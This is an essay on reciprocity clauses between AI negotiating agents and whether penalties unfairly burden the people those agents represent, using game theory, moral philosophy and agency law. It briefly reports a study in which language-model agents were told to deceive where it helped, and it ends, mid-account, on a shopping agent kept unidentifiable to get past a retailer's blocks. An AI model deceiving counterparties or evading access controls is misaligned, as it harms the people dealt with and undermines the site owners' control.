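# Reciprocity clauses between AI agents and fairness to the people those agents represent

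## What a reciprocity clause does and who bears the cost

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf. It may have access to a bank account or negotiate a supply contract. When two people's agents deal with each other, each agent has to weigh the interests of the person it represents against those of the other person. A company, rather than either of the two people, wrote the rules for that weighing, usually long before the deal came up.

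A reciprocity clause is one rule such a company might write. Under it, an agent shows restraint toward another agent only if the other agent's rules call for similar restraint, and it bargains harder with the rest. The clause is appealing because an agent that is considerate to everyone is easy to exploit. But when one agent bargains harder with another, the person the other agent represents bears the loss, and that person may never have read the rules that triggered it. Judging whether this is fair to them starts with establishing who does what.

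The developer is the company that trains an agent's model or sets the standing rules of conduct the agent acts on. The principal is the person the agent acts for, who gains or loses by the result. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses "principal" in much the same way, for an individual or group with its own objectives, and contrasts an agent acting for such a principal with a single chatbot that tries to serve every user. The counterparty is the other agent in a dealing, together with the person it represents.

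An agent's code is the set of standing rules for how it weighs its principal's interests against other people's, not the program text that a computer executes. A restrained code favors the principal only as far as impartially justified rules would allow, and a partial code favors the principal more than that. A restrained agent still takes its principal's side by keeping the principal's secrets and trying to get a good price.

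### A developer's code in practice

OpenAI publishes such a code, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest revision on October 29, 2026. The revision rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and showing care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what remains. OpenAI calls these businesses "developers", but here "developer" means OpenAI, and includes a business only when it sets an agent's standing rules itself.

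This code also covers the counterparty, though less prominently, since care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a section on side effects that users could not override, under which a model should prefer whatever disrupts people least, including non-users. In the 2026 revision, OpenAI moved the section from the highest level of authority to user defaults, so a user can now override it by explicit instruction. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the move but also reported the opinion of Anthropic's model Opus that it changes nothing in practice. Either way, a company decides how firmly a model must look out for strangers, and can change that decision a year later.

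Other companies decide differently. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which stresses character and virtue. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that Microsoft's draft code is 37 pages long, centers on human control, and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. So agents running different codes will meet. A reciprocity clause is a proposal for what should happen when they do, and researchers have studied it in theory and in simulation.

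### Why an impartial morality lets an agent take sides

Even if everyone's interests count equally, an agent may have reason to favor some people. *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) argues that special duties, such as those people owe to their compatriots, are a way of assigning general duties to particular agents. A lifeguard, for example, has a special responsibility for the swimmers on one stretch of beach, even though their lives are worth no more than anyone else's. If everyone on the sand had the same vague duty to rescue everyone in the water, people would get in each other's way or leave the job to someone else.

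Goodin's model applies easily to AI agents. An agent that knows one person's budget and plans can look after that person better than it can look after a stranger, and if every person has such an agent, everyone is looked after. But Goodin holds that special duties have no moral force of their own and that general considerations can override them, so an agent that serves its principal by stripping the other person of most of the gain loses its justification for putting its principal first. The model also assumes that everyone has a capable agent, and people with a weak agent or none lack adequate protection.

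Critics object that this sort of argument gets loyalty wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* argues against consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, that justifying favoritism by its good effects does not make the obligation genuinely special. This objection is serious for friendship, but it seems to me too weak when applied to software, where assignment is plausibly all there is to the relationship.

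Goodin's model explains why each person should have someone on their side but leaves open how far that someone may go. Rule consequentialism is one way to set that limit. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* arrives at, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. A code's expected value is the sum of the value of each possible result of people accepting it, weighted by how likely that result is. Each person's welfare counts the same in the sum, but the code still includes a rule to pay special attention to family and friends, because a society that accepts such a rule would probably contain more good than one that lacks it. Other theories use other tests of impartial justification, such as whether anyone could reasonably reject the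 rule.

Part of the usual argument for loyalty does not apply to machines. Rule consequentialists judge a moral code partly by how hard it is to teach, and children start out strongly partial to themselves and a few others. Training that out of them would be extremely hard, and many utilitarians since Henry Sidgwick have suspected that people who cared equally about everyone would care only weakly about anyone. A developer does not face this trade-off, because an AI agent has no limited supply of affection that concern for strangers would use up. The case for a loyal agent therefore has to rest on Goodin's division of labor and on the value to people of having an agent they can rely on. Those reasons probably justify less favoritism than a parent may show a child.

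Rule consequentialism gives the least guidance where developers choose different codes. It ranks codes by what would happen if nearly everyone accepted the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts "nearly everyone" at about 90 percent, a figure it admits is somewhat arbitrary, and leaves out the remaining tenth so that the code will need rules, mainly about punishment, for dealing with people who reject it. If four companies each supplied a quarter of all agents, each with its own code, no code would come near 90 percent. The theory would still give a partial code no standing for its market share, because it gives an unjustified code no credit for being entrenched. But knowing which code would be best if nearly everyone ran it does not settle how to treat the many agents that run another. Unconditional restraint might work very well if 90 percent of agents practiced it and badly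 if only 25 percent did, because it would then mostly transfer money to partial agents.

Another mismatch is that the theory's punishment rules are meant for people who have themselves failed to accept the right morality. A reciprocity clause affects the principal of a partial agent, who may accept all of that morality even though her agent's developer departed from it.

### Dividing $100

Suppose Omar would sell his van for anything above $5,000 and Lena would pay up to $5,100. A sale creates a $100 gain, which their agents divide by agreeing on a price. If both agents run restrained codes, Lena and Omar get $50 each. If Lena's agent runs a partial code and Omar's runs a restrained one, Lena gets $70, Omar gets $20, and the other $10 is lost to the delay and repeated checking that hard bargaining causes. If both agents run partial codes, the loss rises to $30 and each person gets $35. The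 figures are invented, but they form a standard prisoner's dilemma.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each follow their own interests and reach a result worse for both than cooperation. Lena does better with a partial agent whichever kind Omar has. She gets $70 instead of $50 if his agent is restrained, and $35 instead of $20 if it is partial. The same is true for Omar. Yet each gets $50 if both agents are restrained and only $35 if both are partial. Game theorists write the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to exploit (here $70), R the reward for mutual cooperation ($50), P the punishment for mutual defection ($35) and S the "sucker's payoff" ($20). The example also meets the extra condition for repeated play, 2R > T + S, because two restrained agents produce $100 a deal, while taking turns exploiting each other would produce only $90.

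### Making conduct depend on the other side's program

In the ordinary dilemma, each side moves without knowing what the other will do. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz removed that restriction in his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's account, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program receives the other's text as input before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others stay the same.

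The simplest program that uses this compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Here, cooperating means showing restraint and defecting means bargaining hard. If Lena and Omar both submit this program, each gets $50. If Lena submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so Omar's program bargains hard and she gets at most $35. Neither has a reason to switch, so the outcome of $50 each is stable even in a single meeting, without reputations or a court to enforce it. It is also stable for both to submit programs that always bargain hard, which gets them $35 each.

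The copy test is far too strict for real use. If two companies wrote equally considerate programs in different words, each program would treat the other company's customers as adversaries. Later researchers loosened the test. Some studied programs that cooperate if they can prove certain statements about the other program, and others studied programs that use partial information to estimate how similar the other one is. A reciprocity clause loosens the test further by requiring only that the degree of restraint match, whatever the wording.

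Applying a reciprocity clause requires an agent to recognize restraint in other agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 programs written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84 percent when they had scrambled every name in the program. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would presumably do better, but 88 percent accuracy still means an error in about one case in eight. Under a reciprocity clause, such an error would mean misclassifying another agent as running a partial code when it does not, or the reverse.

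The researchers then had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision, with each side able to read the other's previous program. They told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents wrote mostly defensive programs, and the others exploited them only moderately. The programs examined their opponents' text most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on how the other side had behaved, and in the prisoner's dilemma they drifted toward simple strategies that return cooperation for cooperation. The researchers also simulated populations in which higher earners multiply, and the long-run outcome depended on the game. Pure payoff maximizers took over the population in a game about collecting coins on a grid, while in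 the prisoner's dilemma a cooperative population and a deceptive one were each stable.

These experiments assume that each side can read the other's program in full, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. A commercial agent's code is harder to read, because its effects lie in the weights of a neural network and the published document is only a guide to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Some of the gap is deliberate, since OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Training also contributes to the gap when it teaches the wrong lesson or generalizes in ways nobody intended. An agent that relied on the published document could therefore match a restraint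 that the other agent does not show.

### What matching and penalties cost

If Omar's agent has a reciprocity clause and reads Lena's agent correctly, it treats other restrained agents as before but switches to matching with Lena's. Matching means that it treats Lena only as favorably as her agent's code would treat Omar. Both agents now bargain hard, so Lena's share falls from $70 to $35 and Omar's rises from $20 to $35.

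A penalty is treatment worse than matching, meant to punish or deter even if this also hurts the agent's own principal. For example, Omar's agent might stall for a week after the price is settled to make partial codes less attractive in future. Suppose this leaves Lena with $25 and Omar with $30.

| Lena's agent | Omar's agent | Lena gets | Omar gets | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Restrained | $50 | $50 | $0 |
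| Partial | Restrained, no clause | $70 | $20 | $10 |
| Partial | Restrained, matches | $35 | $35 | $30 |
| Partial | Restrained, penalizes | $25 | $30 | $45 |

Switching from matching to the penalty costs Omar $5 and Lena $10, so Omar gives up 50 cents for every dollar his agent takes from her. He may never notice, because the $30 he gets is still more than the $20 he would get from an agent with no clause, and a developer could truthfully advertise the penalizing agent as an improvement on that. He would have to compare it with matching to see that he is paying for a policy whose benefits, if there are any, go mostly to other people in later deals.

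The table has no column for either developer. The company that wrote Lena's partial code loses nothing on this sale. It loses business later if Lena learns that she got $35 because of its code and switches agents, or if enough customers like her do the same. The law may assign responsibility for an agent's actions differently, but the principals bear the immediate loss.

The size of Lena's loss depends on the baseline, the treatment with which her outcome is compared. Matching costs her $35 compared with the $70 she would have had from an agent with no clause, and $15 compared with the $50 that two restrained agents would have given her. Compared with no sale at all, she is $35 ahead. Much of the disagreement about whether the clause wrongs her is about which baseline to use.

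### Four grades of worse treatment

"Treating someone worse" covers acts that differ a good deal morally, and a defense that works for one of them may fail for another.

The mildest response is to withdraw a courtesy. Omar's agent might normally hold the van overnight without a deposit, or mention a cheaper insurer. If it stops doing so for partial agents such as Lena's, she loses a convenience she had no claim to.

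Matching takes more from Lena, half of what she would otherwise have had. But Omar's agent does to Lena only what her own agent would do to Omar, and it does so for the ordinary reason that Omar ends up with more money.

That reason doesn't apply to a penalty, because a penalty leaves Omar with less than matching would have given him. A developer that wanted its agents to penalize would also have to reconcile this with the rest of its code. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI barred its models from adopting the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", except where that is strictly a means to following legitimate instructions. An agent can drive a hard bargain within that rule because its user wants a good price, but an agent that spends $5 of its user's money to discipline another company's customers, when the user hasn't asked it to, looks a lot like an enforcer.

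The most serious is a breach of a basic duty, such as the duty not to defraud. Omar's agent might lie about the brakes, or take the payment and keep the van. A literal reading of the definition of matching could permit this. If Lena's agent runs a code that allows fraud, and Omar's agent treats Lena only as favorably as that code would treat Omar, then Omar's agent must be ready to defraud her. A defensible clause therefore needs a minimum standard of treatment that applies whatever the other agent's code is. Rule consequentialists have grounds for one, since the code they favor prohibits lying, stealing and promise-breaking, with an exception for preventing disasters that would not cover a poor price for a van. In the Model Spec, such a standard would fit naturally among the rules that neither users nor businesses can override, which already require models to avoid breaking the law.

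The four grades are not ranked by dollar amount. A lie about the brakes that costs Lena $5 breaches a basic duty, while matching can cost her $35 without breaching one.

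## The case that penalizing the represented person is unjust

When Omar's agent penalizes Lena, she gets $25 from the van sale instead of the $35 that matching would have left her. She did not lie to Omar or haggle with him. A company decided how her agent would bargain, and she loses $10 because of that decision. This can seem unjust for at least four different reasons, and answering one may not answer the others.

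One complaint is about desert, since Lena did nothing to deserve worse treatment. Another is about opportunity, since she may have had no fair chance to avoid the penalty. A third is about leverage, since Omar's agent hurts her to influence the developer. A fourth is about sorting, since his agent treats her worse because of the product she uses, regardless of how she has behaved.

A month's notice and a free switch to another agent would answer the complaint about opportunity but not the one about desert, because failing to switch apps is hardly a wrong. Matching avoids the complaint about leverage, since Omar benefits whether or not any company rewrites its code. But matching and withdrawing a courtesy both still sort people by the product they use. Lena's product predicts how her agent will treat Omar, which gives his agent a reason to be careful. Punishing Lena, though, requires evidence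 of how she herself behaves, and the product is poor evidence of that.

The strength of these complaints depends on how a person came to have the agent. Imagine three buyers in Lena's place, all with the same partial agent and penalized down to $25. Carla read the reviews and picked the agent because it is ruthless with sellers. Dev bought a phone and never changed the agent that came with it. Emma's employer gives her a fixed allowance for a work van, lets her keep what she doesn't spend, and requires her to buy through an agent the company chose.

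### Choice and circumstance

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but not through their own choices. Knight's *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013) explains that most versions rely on the distinction between option luck and brute luck, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew in 1981. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble, where someone accepts an isolated risk they should have anticipated and could have declined, such as buying shares. Brute luck is the outcome of risks that were not deliberate gambles, such as being hit by a meteorite. Dworkin thinks that if people started with equal resources, equality gives those who lose gambles no claim to help, because the chance of losing was a fair exchange for the chance of winning.

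Carla's penalty looks like option luck, the result of a gamble she chose to take. She chose a partial agent because it could win $70 deals, and she accepted the risk that it would meet an agent that retaliates. This assumes that reciprocity clauses were public knowledge when she chose. If nobody had heard of them, retaliation was not among the risks she chose to take.

Dev could have declined the preinstalled agent, but it is much less clear that he should have anticipated losing money because of it. On Knight's account, Richard Arneson, another early luck egalitarian, wants people to be equally able to navigate their options, unless the options make up for any difference in ability or people are themselves responsible for it. A settings page that Dev can't understand does not meet that standard. Insurance could change his position, since Dworkin treats the decision to buy or refuse it as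 a gamble in its own right. If the phone came with an offer to reimburse any penalties for $1 a month, and Dev understood the offer and turned it down, a later penalty would be close to option luck.

Emma's case is brute luck. She chose her job, but Dworkin defines option luck in terms of an isolated risk, and she could not take the job without this one.

Luck egalitarianism gives Emma only limited support, because her agent's advantage is also brute luck. Without a clause, she would get $70 and Omar would get $20, and neither of them chose that split. Matching evens out their shares, but the penalty then leaves her $5 behind Omar through no choice of her own. A luck egalitarian therefore has a reason to object to the penalty but little reason to protect Emma's $70. The objection to the penalty is weaker if Emma is far richer than Omar, because luck egalitarians care about how people's advantages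 compare overall. Her bad luck might also give her a claim to compensation from society but no claim on Omar.

Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the term "luck egalitarianism" as a critic of the view, raised two objections to it. First, it would deny help to people ruined by their own bad choices, such as an uninsured driver who causes a crash and is badly hurt. By the same reasoning, Carla's choice cannot justify unlimited losses. Second, applying the view requires intrusive judgments about how responsible people are for their situations. An agent that penalized Carla and spared Emma would have to find out why each uses her particular agent. Anderson thinks it is disrespectful for a state to make such judgments, and they would hardly be more welcome from an AI agent selling a van.

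### Hart's fair opportunity

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why a sanction requires a chance to avoid it. He asked why criminal law excuses people who acted by accident, by mistake or under threat, and rejected the common answer that such people are not wicked. Hart argued that many crimes, such as breaches of a state transport monopoly, may not be immoral, yet courts can fairly punish people who commit them voluntarily.

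A second answer came from Jeremy Bentham, who thought punishment wasteful where the threat of it could not have worked. Hart objected that punishing someone who could not have been deterred may still deter others, because they can't hope to escape punishment with a false excuse. If efficiency were all that mattered, a harsher system that allowed no excuses might be better.

In his own explanation, Hart treats the law as a "choosing system" that tells people the penalties for certain acts and leaves them to decide. Excuses let people predict fairly well whether the law will punish them, and make the outcome depend largely on their choices. They also ensure that an offender who is punished has at least had the satisfaction of doing what he wanted. According to Nayfeld's summary of Hart's rule in *Criminal Responsibility*, the state may punish only people who broke the law, have certain capacities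 and had a fair opportunity to obey. Nayfeld traces the rule to liberty and justice rather than utility.

Carla has most of what Hart wanted to secure. She can foresee the penalty and avoid it by picking another agent, and she has enjoyed her agent's gains in other deals. Dev has had similar gains, but without knowing where they came from or what penalty they might bring. Emma might foresee the penalty and still be unable to avoid it. Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* that blame and punishment presuppose a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. That opportunity requires both competence (the ability to recognize reasons and act on them) and control over one's situation. Emma is competent but has no control over which agent represents her.

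None of the three meets Hart's other condition, that the person broke a rule. Carla comes closest, since she sought an agent that would take more than its share, but no legislature has prohibited that. A developer could reply that $10 off a van deal is a price, not a punishment. Hart did distinguish punishment from a tax on conduct, and the reply seems fair for matching, but it fails for a penalty, whose only purpose is to punish or deter.

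The developer might also say that exceptions for people like Emma would weaken the pressure on companies with partial codes. Hart accepted that excuses can make threats less effective. He thought we should keep excuses anyway, because they protect the individual against the claims of everyone else. Anyone who gives them up, he thought, should admit to sacrificing one principle for another. He also conceded that legal freedoms may be worthless to people too poor or weak to use them. If restrained agents cost much more than partial ones, Dev's freedom to switch may be worthless to him for the same reason.

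### Scanlon's value of choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), T. M. Scanlon built on Hart's idea and applied it well beyond punishment. Scanlon is a contractualist, meaning he thinks an act is right if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. People can reasonably demand some control over what happens to them. Choosing from a menu usually gets a diner the food she wants. A present chosen by the giver has a meaning that a better one chosen by an expert would lack, and being allowed to choose can mark a person as competent. Nobody wants the opportunity to be penalized, so with penalties, choice is valuable only as protection.

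Scanlon's main example is a town that has to dig up and move hazardous waste, which will release some chemicals into the air. Officials put up fences and signs, wet the material down, cover the trucks and warn everyone to stay indoors. One man misses every warning, goes for his usual walk and suffers lung damage. A woman hears the warnings, gets curious and climbs the fence.

Scanlon argues that the woman has no complaint because the town gave her a good opportunity to stay safe, along with its other precautions. He rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, the natural idea that she gave up her right to complain by choosing to go in. He also describes a man who heard the warning, forgot it, and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. This man never decided to take a risk, but he cannot complain either if the town did enough to warn and protect him.

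Dev's complaint might therefore be weaker under Scanlon's test than under Dworkin's. If the phone displayed a clear warning and offered an easy switch, Dev cannot complain merely because he tapped past it and forgot. But "enough" is a demanding standard. The town used newspapers, mailings, radio, television and sound trucks, and a paragraph deep in a phone's terms of service falls far short of that.

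Emma gains nothing from warnings, because she cannot act on them. She took her job voluntarily, but Scanlon denies that a voluntary choice shows that others did enough for the person who made it. She needs an alternative she can use, such as an offer from Omar's agent, before the bargaining starts, to have both sides follow restrained rules for this one sale. Making the offer would take almost no effort, and Scanlon thinks people can reasonably reject an arrangement that holds them to choices made under very bad conditions when others could easily improve those conditions. But even this offer would not help Emma if her employer has locked her agent's settings.

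Carla has the weakest complaint, though the options she had also matter. If nearly every seller's agent in her town were partial, she might have picked a ruthless one to protect herself. Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, reports that many philosophers hold people responsible for the disadvantages their choices bring only if the available options met certain conditions.

Scanlon also compares waste removal with punishment, and two of the differences bear on penalties. The town does not want anyone to breathe the chemicals, but punishment harms people intentionally, which he thinks usually makes the harm harder to justify. A penalty therefore needs a stronger justification, though matching arguably does not. The second difference favors the clause. The acts that criminal law punishes are mostly wrong anyway, so people lose nothing that counts morally when they can no longer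 commit them safely. Similarly, if a restrained code already favors the principal as far as impartial rules allow, Carla has little claim to profit from a partial code without risking a penalty.

The town is one authority warning people about one danger, and its warnings still failed to reach someone. Reciprocity clauses would come from competing companies, and Dev might face ten of them, each with its own definition of "partial." I think this is the biggest practical obstacle to meeting Scanlon's standard.

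### Punishing a group through its members

Penalizing everyone who uses a certain company's agent resembles collective punishment, which moral philosophers often criticize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous" because only individuals bear guilt, and only for conduct they thought wrong. Stephen Sverdlik argued that it is unfair to blame people for results they did not intend. R. S. Downie held that groups cannot have moral faults because only individuals can make faulty decisions.

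Pasternak (2011), in *The Distributive Effect of Collective Punishment*, separates two questions that this debate tends to merge. The first is whether a group can be a proper target of punishment, and the second is whether the burden may fall on its members. She illustrates both with the proposed academic boycott of Israeli universities. Even if the universities as institutions deserved condemnation for their actions, a boycott would harm their individual academics, and that harm needs its own justification.

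The second problem is the one that matters for reciprocity clauses. A developer makes decisions and publishes rules, so it is a plausible target for blame, but the penalty falls on Emma, who isn't even a member of the company. Pasternak's later book (2021) defends passing some costs on to members. Collins writes in a review of the book that when a state pays compensation for its wrongs, this almost always reduces what its residents would otherwise enjoy. Pasternak concludes that this is usually justified in democracies, at least for most residents. Customers don't vote on an agent's code, so that conclusion doesn't easily apply to them.

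None of this proves that only guilty people may be made to bear a burden. Kelly (2011), in *Reparative Justice*, argues that a person can be at fault without being fully culpable or deserving to suffer and, citing Pasternak's chapter, suggests that there may be "shared liability without guilt". If so, the complaint about desert rules out treating Emma as a wrongdoer but not, by itself, asking her to bear a burden. The objection then depends more on whether she had a fair chance to avoid that burden.

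### The Osaka experiment

People seem to hold back when a penalty would fall on a bystander. In Fu, Hanaki and Wang's *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), 78 people at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points in each of ten rounds. The first side proposed a split, which the second side could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first side refused the counteroffer, it made a final offer, and if the second side refused that, both got nothing. At each new stage, the first side's points fell to 60 percent of their previous value and the second side's to 40 percent. Participants earned 40 yen a point for one randomly chosen round.

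Researchers assigned 26 people to each of three conditions. In the first, people bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with an AI agent running GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. In the third, the AI's points could become a person's money, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned against someone else. The researchers counted any offer that gave the responder fewer than 50 points as unfair.

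| Counterpart | Average opening offer people made | Unfair opening offers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI, points may go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

Turning down an unfair offer is much like a penalty, since it usually leaves both sides worse off. People turned down 18 of 129 unfair offers from the AI when nobody would benefit from its earnings, but only 3 of 126 when a person might. The AI nearly always offered exactly 40 points in both conditions, so better offers do not explain the difference.

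When people faced each other, a refusal also took money from a person, yet they refused unfair offers about as often as they did with the AI that earned for nobody. They were more lenient only when the person who stood to lose had not made the offer, which is close to the distinction that Emma would draw. I would be cautious about this result because human offers varied more than the AI's, each condition had only 26 people, most of them undergraduates, and the simplest statistical comparison treats repeated decisions by the same person as independent. To avoid steering participants, the researchers also never told them outright that another participant could be affected, so participants had to work it out.

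A larger study could settle those doubts, but it would still be about what people feel. Behavior in the laboratory would also be an odd guide to justice. People spared the possible beneficiary when they answered an offer, but when they made one, they did not offer the AI significantly more for that person's sake. Fu and colleagues suspect that the advantage of moving first crowded out their concern. A company with a partial code could also exploit people's reluctance to hurt a bystander by letting a sympathetic customer bear the loss from every refusal. Voorhoeve cites older studies in which people gave priority to reducing harms that victims could not avoid by choosing well, though they would also spend a good deal on preventing avoidable ones. These findings suggest that Hart and Scanlon describe a widespread attitude, but whether it is right depends on their arguments.

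### Whether the objection proves too much

People often lose out through the choices of those who represent them. A client can lose a case because her lawyer filed late, and a driver whose insurer pays slowly may find that garages want cash first. Most people accept such losses, so the objection cannot rest on the premise that they are always unjust.

These cases differ from a penalty in ways that support the objection. A client can usually choose her lawyer, dismiss him and sue him for negligence. A defendant with a court-appointed lawyer is more like Emma, and making him bear the consequences of the lawyer's mistakes is much harder to defend. The garage asks for cash because it wants to be paid, whether or not the insurer reforms, so its policy resembles matching.

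The law also makes exceptions to the principle of fair opportunity. Hart notes that some offenses, such as selling adulterated milk, allow no excuse even for people who took proper care. These offenses are mostly petty and usually carry a fine, but many lawyers still dislike them. Contract law protects people who deal in good faith, so a party who signed by mistake cannot always use the mistake against someone who honestly relied on the signature. Omar could therefore hold Emma to the price her agent accepted, even if she had little say in choosing that agent. That gives him the benefit of the deal, but it does not give his agent a right to make her worse off in order to punish a company.

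Dillbary and Miceli (2023) count sobriety checkpoints, profiling and mass arrests as collective punishments, and observe that lawmakers and police often choose them despite saying they dislike punishing the innocent. This shows that the practice is common, but that is a weak argument that it is just, since critics have attacked many of these methods. Checkpoints seem easier to defend than profiling, partly because they stop every driver for a minute or two instead of singling people out by a trait. A penalty for using a certain company's agent is closer to profiling.

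The narrower objection that survives is that an agent should not impose a larger loss on someone than it needs to protect its own principal, unless that person had a fair chance to avoid it. This objection is strong in Emma's case, depends in Dev's on how good the warning was, and is weak in Carla's. The size of the loss matters too, and $10 on one van is about as minor as a fine for watered milk. But an agent may make hundreds of deals a year for the same person, and every developer that adopted a penalizing clause could add its own charge.

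## The case that people answer for the agents they choose and profit from

If Lena had sent her cousin to buy the van and the cousin had cheated Omar, few people would object to Omar asking Lena to put it right. She chose the cousin and kept the savings. Defenders of penalties can make much the same case about her AI agent, on three separate grounds: she authorized it to act for her, she profits from how it acts, and by using it she arguably joins the group behind its code.

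These arguments could establish two different things. One is that Lena is liable, meaning that she has to compensate Omar for his loss. Someone can be liable without being at fault. In many US states, for example, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The other is that Lena deserves worse treatment, meaning that her own conduct makes it fitting for her to lose out, even if nobody gains from it.

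Suppose Omar's agent has no clause, so Lena gets $70 and Omar gets $20 instead of $50 each. Lena could then hand over the $20 she gained from her agent's partiality, or she could cover Omar's whole $30 loss, which includes the $10 wasted by hard bargaining.

| What happens | Lena ends with | Omar ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Lena keeps everything | $70 | $20 |
| Lena gives up her extra gain | $50 | $40 |
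| Lena compensates Omar in full | $40 | $50 |
| Omar's agent matches | $35 | $35 |
| Omar's agent penalizes | $25 | $30 |

Either payment leaves both people better off than matching or a penalty would, because only the original $10 is lost. A payment is harder to arrange, since Omar would have to find out how much a restrained sale would have earned him, and few people would go to court over $30. But Lena still has $40 after paying full compensation, so her liability alone cannot justify leaving her with $25. Matching also leaves her with less than $40, but its defenders rely mainly on Omar's right to protect himself.

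### Authorization

The argument from authorization borrows from agency law, the law on people who act for others. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary that US courts often follow, agency begins when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. If the agent makes a deal within its authority, the principal has to honor it. Employers also have to pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. The principal chose the agent and can instruct or dismiss it, so she is usually a better person to bear the loss than a stranger.

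Lena did at least some of this. She told the agent to buy a van, and she has to pay the price it agreed to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

The Restatement does not count software as an agent. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which seems to make Lena even more answerable for the result, as if she had haggled by telephone. But unlike a telephone, her agent came with a bargaining policy that a company wrote.

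That kind of difference matters in agency law. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a moving company, is usually not liable for the wrongs the movers commit, because she tells them where to take the furniture and they decide how to do it. Lena seems more like the moving company's customer than an employer with a driver on the payroll, since she set the task and the budget, and the developer decided how hard to bargain.

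Agency law also protects strangers partly because they cannot see what a principal told her agent in private. This is a weaker reason to hold Lena responsible, because a reciprocity clause takes effect only after Omar's agent has assessed her agent's code. Omar's agent may well understand that code better than she does.

Even a principal who clearly owes compensation for an agent's act may not be punished for it. Courts add punitive damages to compensation in order to punish and deter. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts allows them against a principal for an agent's act only if the principal authorized both the act and the manner of doing it, was reckless in choosing or keeping an unfit agent, or approved the act later, or if the agent was a manager acting within the scope of the job. Some states allow punitive damages in more cases, but the Restatement's rule fits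 the three buyers well. Carla, who picked her agent because it is ruthless, authorized the manner as well as the purchase. Dev authorized only the purchase. Emma barely authorized even the purchase, because her employer chose the agent and made her use it.

Defenders of penalties can reply that authorization grows over time. Once Dev learns how his agent bargains, keeping it starts to look like approval, so a penalty on his tenth deal is easier to defend than one on his first. This reply is good if someone tells Dev how the agent bargains and he can easily switch. It doesn't justify penalizing Emma, who couldn't dismiss the agent even if she knew everything about it.

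So the authorization argument supports holding people to the deals their agents make. Its support for making them pay for the harm their agents cause is weaker, and it supports treating people worse only if they authorized the way their agent behaves.

### One agent, several companies

Agency law developed around a relationship between two people, a principal who gives instructions and an agent who carries them out. An AI agent usually involves more parties. One company might train the model that Lena's agent runs on, another might host it, and a third might build the van-buying app and write the instructions for every customer's agent, while Lena adds a sentence about the van she wants.

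Any of them, except perhaps the host, could have caused the hard bargaining. The first company may have rewarded the model in training for getting low prices. The app maker may have told it never to accept a first counteroffer. Lena may have typed "be tough". Omar's agent would see the same behavior in each case, and inspecting the model alone would not reveal the app maker's instructions or Lena's.

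A human agent can also refuse an improper instruction, and can usually be sued himself if he follows it. Software has no money and cannot be a defendant, so the share of responsibility that Lena's cousin would have borne has to go to either the companies or Lena. US courts have only begun to decide which, and the most prominent case so far concerns shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon tried other technical blocks, sent a cease-and-desist letter, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer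 Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

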